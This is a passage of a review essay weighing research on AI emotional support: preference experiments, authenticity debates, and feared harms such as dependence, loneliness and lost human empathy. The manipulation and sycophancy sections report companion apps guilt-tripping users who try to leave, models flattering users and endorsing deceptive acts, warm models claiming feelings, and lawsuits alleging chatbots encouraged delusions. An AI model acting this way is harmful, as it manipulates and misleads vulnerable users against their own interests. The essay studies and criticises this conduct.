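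The other main limit is that people rated only replies from the source they had chosen. Someone who turned over an AI card was willing to accept an AI's reply, so the study cannot show how they would have rated one they didn't want. This matters for the essay, since a lonely person may talk to a chatbot because the person they would rather talk to isn't there.

### When people do not get what they chose

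Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested this directly. In two of their experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. They were then assigned a partner largely at random, told which kind it was, and exchanged messages with it for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The analysis covered 944 people, including 171 who preferred a human but were assigned an AI.

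People who had chosen the AI and got it rated their conversations much higher on empathy, enjoyment, satisfaction and wanting to continue than people who talked to a human stranger did. People who had wanted a human but got the AI rated it about the same as others rated their human partners, except that they were somewhat more satisfied.

A language model scored the AI's replies as no less empathic in the conversations with people who had wanted a human, so the difference in ratings seems to come from how people received the replies. Disappointment may not be the cause, because participants chose for themselves, and those who chose a human already thought less of AI's emotional support. They might have rated the AI lower even if nobody had asked them to choose. Either way, the ratings in the studies by Wenger and colleagues are probably too favorable to AI, because every AI reply went to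 someone who had just asked for one.

Shi and colleagues disagree with Wenger and colleagues about what people choose. Across Shi and colleagues' three experiments, between 63% and 76% of participants preferred to talk to the AI. Shi and colleagues suggest that a live conversation with a stranger makes people worry more about being judged than a single written reply does. Participants expected a human to be more supportive than an AI, but also much more judgmental. Those who talked to a human found their partner less judgmental than they had expected.

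The answer changes again when people can think of a friend or a therapist rather than a stranger, and most then want a person. In a further study, run with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues asked 981 people whether they would choose an AI, a human or both for talking about personal issues. At the start of the study, 82% included a human and 25% included an AI.

These preferences can change, as Inzlicht and colleagues had suggested. The 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. By the end, 32% would choose an AI for personal issues and 76.5% would choose a human. Among those asked to discuss personal matters, the share choosing an AI rose from 32% to 43%, while among those given impersonal topics it hardly changed. This may explain why Cameron and Wenger did not find that frequent users of AI were more willing to choose its empathy, since people can use AI often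 without learning what it is like to confide in it.

After a single five-minute conversation with an AI, 70% of participants said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. Those who had originally asked for a human ended up rating the AI's emotional support as highly as those who had asked for an AI had rated it before the conversation. The researchers asked people what they would choose but did not track whom they actually turned to. Still, the results count against Perry's suggestion that knowing the source ruins the experience, because everyone knew whether they were talking to an AI or a human.

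### Effort and commitment

Perry and Inzlicht now largely agree on the facts. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg, Inzlicht and Perry, 2026) describes "two dueling effects and a paradox". People rate AI's language as more empathic than humans', rate a message as less empathic when they believe an AI wrote it, and still prefer human empathy even if they have to wait for it. The review covers 23 studies, many of them short-term, according to APS Observer's *Teaching*. Cameron has also edited a book with Perry, *Empathy and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Perry and Inzlicht still disagree about why people prefer humans and how much weight to give that preference.

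Evidence from Wenger and colleagues partly supports Perry's effort-based explanation. The more effort participants thought had gone into a reply, the more empathic they found it and the more heard they felt. In the second and third studies, this link was stronger for human replies than for AI ones, as Perry would expect. But participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. Wenger said in the Penn State interview that they may have answered as if the AI were a person, or may really have perceived effort in what it wrote. Either way, readers respond to how much effort a message seems to have taken, even if it took almost none.

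Perry (2026) extends the argument in *Empathy as a predictive signal*, proposing that empathy helps people predict how others will treat them. If a colleague gives up an evening to listen to you after your divorce, you learn that the two of you are closer than you thought, and that you could probably call on them again. The signal weakens when empathy takes little effort, is automated, or is outsourced. Ong similarly told the Association for Psychological Science that empathy between people builds relationships they can turn to later. A chatbot will also be available next month, but it would be there for anyone, so you can't learn from its sympathy where you stand with it.

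Rubin and colleagues found that people value a human's message less when they suspect that AI helped write it. The machine's lack of feeling does not fully explain this, because a friend who asks ChatGPT to polish a condolence letter may be as sad as one who writes it alone. If empathy is a signal of commitment, the polished letter signals less because it took less effort. Readers may also doubt that the friend meant the words.

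Perry's account does not easily explain why people prefer humans even in experiments where the human is an anonymous stranger they will never hear from again, since a stranger's reply is almost no evidence of future support. Perry could answer that people carry over a habit from ordinary life, where those who comfort us are usually people we will see again. If she is right, experiments with strangers leave out most of what makes human empathy valuable, and people should prefer humans to AI by a much wider margin when the humans are their friends.

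### Feeling cared for without anyone caring

Some critics would object to empathic AI even if every recipient felt perfectly cared for. In *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?*, Shteynberg, Halpern and colleagues (2024) compare it to the experience machine, a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The machine could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, and you would believe they were real while you were connected. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to write the novel and have the friend, not just feel as if they did. On this analogy, people want others to care about them as well as to feel cared for, and a chatbot can supply only the feeling.

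If that is correct, experiments on how recipients feel cannot settle the question, since people in Nozick's machine would also rate their experience highly. The essay is open to this objection because it judges AI's empathy largely by its effect on the recipient. But the analogy is imperfect. Nozick's machine deceives its users, whereas Inzlicht and colleagues insist that users must know they are talking to a program. Plugging in for life also means giving up the real world, while someone can talk to a chatbot for ten minutes and then phone her sister. Refusing the machine shows that people want more than pleasant experiences, but not that a pleasant experience is worthless when the real thing is unavailable. The case for AI's empathy is strongest in that situation.

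*Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence*, an article in The Conversation, argues that replacing human recognition with a simulation is disrespectful because it treats the person in need as an object, as if it didn't matter whether anybody really listens. This objection resembles D'Cruz's argument about judging people. It is most convincing when a hospital or care home makes the substitution for its patients, and less so when an adult chooses to talk to a chatbot at two in the morning.

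Tagesson and Stenseke, philosophers at Lund University, defend artificial empathy against Perry. They accept that current AI probably feels nothing but deny that the value of its empathy depends on what recipients think of it. A parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child believes in it, and therapy can help people who distrust psychologists. This is true, but both examples involve a person who may really care. And if empathy can be valuable when the recipient doesn't feel it, perhaps it can also lack value when the recipient does, which would weaken the essay's argument.

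Inzlicht and his colleagues also argue that attitudes can change. In an experiment they describe, participants who were told that an AI had caring motives found it more empathetic than other participants did. By most accounts, though, today's chatbots have no such motives, so a company that encouraged this belief would gain users' trust by misleading them.

Tagesson and Stenseke dispute the argument from scarcity by citing a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more likely to hug a member of another group. They suggest that the recipients would not think the hugs less genuine if they found out about this belief. That seems right, but a hug still takes a person's time, even if that person believes empathy is unlimited.

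Their most interesting suggestion addresses the worry that AI empathy can't make people feel special. Future AI could attach itself to one user, consider "*that* person more important than any other", and deepen its responses as the relationship grew. Such a companion might well make people feel unique, but it would lack the impartiality for which Inzlicht and colleagues praised ChatGPT. A company could also sell the same devotion to millions of people, and users who realized this might feel less special again.

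Inzlicht, Cameron and Bloom have since disagreed about how much real feeling matters. In 2024, Bloom published "Get real: a reply to critics" in his newsletter, Small Potatoes, which also ran a piece by Inzlicht and Cameron on whether AI must feel anything for its empathy to matter. Wenger and colleagues cite Bloom's post and Perry's 2023 paper as sceptical of AI's empathy because it is not authentic, but they cite "In praise of empathic AI", which Bloom co-wrote, as advocating it.

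Inzlicht and Cameron think that what the recipient feels may matter more than whether AI's empathy is real. They do not claim that AI feels anything, and with Wenger they now write that its expressions of empathy "are, in reality, fake", which is much blunter than the essay's neutral language. Cameron told Penn State in October 2026 that researchers should take people "at their word" when they say that AI's empathy is valuable to them.

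Bloom has also stood by the essay's argument. In *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem* (*The New Yorker*, 2025), he restated it, writing that AI might in some ways be better company than many real people. He worries that chatbots may succeed in relieving loneliness, because he thinks the discomfort of loneliness shapes people in ways they would miss if it were gone.

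## Which harms do the authors fear, and have they appeared?

Inzlicht, Cameron, D'Cruz and Bloom worried that empathic AI might make loneliness worse, though Bloom's later worry is that chatbots will relieve it too well. They also feared that empathic AI would deceive people, weaken their capacity for empathy, manipulate them and encourage them to behave badly. They give each risk a few sentences and little evidence, which is reasonable in so short an essay. Later experiments have shown that chatbots can manipulate people and validate them too readily. The fears about loneliness and the decline of human empathy are still mostly conjecture.

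### Deception

Inzlicht and colleagues call it "dishonest and manipulative" to offer people empathy without telling them it comes from AI. This is a moral claim, so it doesn't depend on experiments. But the AI label penalty gives companies a motive to hide the source, since the same message can be more comforting when people think a person wrote it.

Some laws now forbid this. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's law imposes similar duties from January 2026, as does the EU's AI Act from August 2026. Virginia's legislature sent two chatbot bills for further study in 2026, according to JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026).

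Inzlicht and colleagues wanted users to know that they are talking to a machine and that the machine probably feels nothing. Disclosure laws mainly address the first point. Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, give the example of a companion app that sends its user a good-morning message. A timer outside the model prompts it to write the check-in. The user may know that her companion is an AI and still believe that it was thinking of her.

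Friendly chatbots can also change what people believe about AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had people talk to either a friendly or a distant chatbot for a month. Those with the friendly one ended up about 5 percentage points more inclined to think that AI really is conscious, although most participants still thought it was not.

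### Getting used to tireless sympathy

The authors' second fear is that people will get used to an AI listener that never tires. A friend who is busy, or who thinks you were partly to blame, may then seem cold. If people withdrew from their friends as a result, AI could worsen the isolation and depression that the authors hoped it would relieve. This is the closest their argument comes to dependence on chatbots, which they don't discuss by name.

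OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the first large trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, neutral voice or expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. (This appears to be the trial in which Shi and colleagues tracked people's changing preferences.) After four weeks, the people who had spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

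This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone having a bad month may both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. The randomized comparisons were less worrying. Once the researchers controlled for time spent, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but also less dependent on the chatbot. People who used the expressive voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed.

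Loneliness fell slightly across the trial, but there was no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT, so something else, such as the time of year, may have caused the fall. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the five minutes the researchers asked for, and received $100 for completing the study. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who choose to talk to a chatbot for hours.

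Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of warmth more directly. In their trial, 2,026 UK adults talked to a version of the Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model warmer or colder by adjusting its internal activity with a steering vector. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in the user, while the colder ones were formal and distant.

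Kirk and colleagues found that people who talked to a warm version were sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points out of 100) and more interested in having an AI companion in future than people who talked to a cold version. Yet their emotional and social health was no better. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth.

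About 23% of participants liked the AI less over time but felt sadder each week to stop talking to it. The researchers regard this pattern as an early sign of dependency, and estimate that for every 20 people who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person will develop it. The pattern falls well short of addiction, and much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI. People can be sorry that something is ending without depending on it. Still, the trial is good evidence that warmth makes people more attached to a chatbot without making them better off, at least over a month.

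Two smaller trials included a group that used no chatbot:

- *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for three weeks. There were 183 participants, and the companion had no overall effect on their loneliness or their relationships, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). A month later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.
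- A trial led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia followed nearly 300 first-term students for two weeks, as described in SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026). Students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely. Those who talked to a highly supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

These results are evidence against both the idea that chatbots cure loneliness and the idea that moderate use causes it. In an earlier week-long study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each conversation than before it. However, loneliness also declined over the week in the control group, perhaps because the researchers' daily check-ins felt caring. Talking to a chatbot may make someone feel better for a short time without making them less lonely in the long term.

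Heavy users may fare worse, but the evidence about them is harder to interpret. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had kept up more intense or personal use had somewhat lower well-being, apparently mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. But the researchers measured in-person contact and final well-being in the same survey, so they couldn't tell which changed first. Feeling worse may have led people to go out less and talk to their chatbots more, rather than the other way round.

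Loneliness and chatbot use may well affect each other. A meta-analysis of 21 papers, summarized in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, found that the two are associated in both directions.

Researchers have not established that people become addicted to chatbots in the clinical sense. A critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* covered 12 studies and found that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the evidence does not demonstrate true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction (Dolan, 2026, in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*). One reason is that many questionnaires adapt questions about smartphones or social media, and may give similar scores to someone who cannot work without ChatGPT and someone who cannot sleep without saying goodnight to it. Some users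 clearly do care a great deal, though. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some grieve when a company updates a companion's personality.

The authors feared that people would come to find human sympathy disappointing, but most of this research measures how lonely or attached people are. The three-week trial came closest to testing that fear because it included questions about participants' relationships, and it found no overall effect. A better test would have people confide in a chatbot for several months and then measure how they respond to comfort from their friends.

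### Letting the machine do the caring

The authors also worry about the people who provide empathy. They mention that AI threatens jobs in the caring professions, but they give no evidence and do not return to the point. They say more about the risk that people in general may let a chatbot write to a bereaved colleague for them, and become less able or less willing to do it themselves. They compare this with GPS, which might make people worse at finding their way around their own cities.

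In *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness*, Shastry, Fernandes and Gray predict that people in distress will turn to chatbots. Chatbots are always available, whereas asking friends for sympathy is an imposition, therapy is expensive, and people often offer advice when you only want comfort. Friends will be glad to let them, because comforting people is tiring and uncomfortable. Shastry and colleagues conclude that the kindness people build by exchanging empathy will disappear unless people use AI only to reinforce human empathy.

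Their claim about friends fits the 2019 experiments by Cameron, Inzlicht and colleagues, in which people tended to avoid empathizing when they had the choice. Their claim about people in distress is weaker. Zhan and colleagues found that chatbots also give plenty of advice, and at the end of Shi and colleagues' month-long study, most participants would still choose a human for personal issues. That share had fallen, as Shastry and colleagues would predict, but only slightly.

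Inzlicht and colleagues counter that people could use AI to make up for their own biases and limitations, and there is some evidence for this. In a study described by the Association for Psychological Science, peer supporters on a mental health platform received AI suggestions for improving their messages, and raters often found the results more empathic than messages people had written alone. The supporters may have relied on the suggestions without becoming better at empathy themselves. To find out, researchers would have to remove the suggestions and see what the supporters wrote next.

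Landes and Everett, in *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*, propose using AI to train people in empathy instead. A nursing student might practise with an LLM that plays a frightened patient, or an LLM might ask students follow-up questions about what they wrote in a course discussion. Any empathy the students developed would be real, even though the AI's was fake.

They don't think ordinary chatbot use will have this effect, because they believe becoming more empathic takes deliberate effort and LLMs tend to reduce the effort people make. They also object to treating AI as a substitute for human empathy, because this turns empathy into something people buy from technology companies. They acknowledge that their own proposal carries some of the same risks, since an AI trainer might teach students to say the right things without caring more, or leave them impatient with real people.

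Landes and Everett report no experiment on whether such training works. The 2019 experiments give some reason for optimism, because people stopped avoiding empathy once they felt they were good at it. If practising with an AI gave people that confidence, it might make them more willing to comfort one another. On present evidence, this is as speculative as the prediction that AI will destroy kindness. The outcome probably depends on whether people use AI to practise comforting others or to avoid doing it.

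### Manipulation

People who feel cared for by an AI may put its interests, or those of its makers, ahead of their own. The authors gave no example in 2023, but some have since appeared in companion apps. Character.AI warned users who were deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love we shared", according to Neuroscience News. This shows that a company was willing to use affectionate language to keep its customers, but not that the tactic works.

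Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues tested that in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They examined 1,200 goodbyes on popular companion apps and found that the apps responded to more than a third with emotional pressure, such as making users feel guilty or hinting that they were about to miss something. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, similar tactics increased engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times. Few people say much after a goodbye, so even a 14-fold increase may amount to a small number of messages.

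These experiments show that emotional appeals from a chatbot can keep people talking after they have decided to stop. However, participants stayed mainly because they were curious or annoyed, whereas the authors predicted that warmth would win users over. A longer conversation is also a minor harm compared with the one the authors feared, that AI would lead people to act against their own best interests. The experiments did not test anything like a chatbot persuading a lonely user to spend money they can't afford, which would be a clearer case.

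Companies could also exploit people's feelings without intending to. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that friendly, relationship-seeking behaviour had increased by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. Developers often train models on people's reactions to short conversations, but in Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found a warm chatbot less engaging after a month than their early reactions had suggested. A developer who gives people what they like at first could therefore produce a chatbot that users become attached to but gain little from.

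### Taking the user's side

Finally, the authors fear that an AI that sympathizes with everything will encourage selfish or harmful behaviour. Their example is a chatbot that validates someone's wish to exploit people close to them. They also cite a news report about a man who, according to his widow, died by suicide after talking with a chatbot.

Chatbots tend to agree with and flatter their users, which researchers now call sycophancy and attribute largely to training models on people's ratings of their replies. Fabes and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and others that found sycophancy in all five AI assistants it tested. The people comparing replies sometimes chose a well-written one that confirmed the user's beliefs over an accurate one, and the models learned from those choices.

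*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, is the main experimental study of how sycophantic AI affects people. It first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. People who talked to a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict, for example by apologizing.

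Since the researchers assigned people to the sycophantic AI at random, the AI caused the difference. The main limitation is that they measured what people said they were willing to do. Someone who feels vindicated may still apologize later, and one conversation can't show how consulting the same chatbot about every quarrel for a year affects a person. In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) suggest that a chatbot and its user can reinforce each other's errors until the user's beliefs become delusional, but they stress how little researchers know about the long-term effects of these conversations.

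The most serious allegations are now before the courts. Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight US states had sued OpenAI that month, following a suit by Florida in June. The eight states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and either assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them.

Sympathy does not have to be sycophantic. A good friend can understand why you lost your temper and still tell you to apologize, and Anat Perry argues that people need this kind of friction to grow socially and morally (Laine Perfas, 2026, in *When lonely hearts turn to AI*). The authors meant something close to this when they wrote that empathy needs "moral discernment". Developers could presumably train a chatbot to do the same, but users may like it less. Cheng's participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, placed more trust in the AI that gave them, and were more willing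 to use it again. This complicates the essay's proposal to study empathy by asking recipients whether they feel understood and cared for, because the people whom a sycophantic chatbot misleads may be among those who feel best understood.
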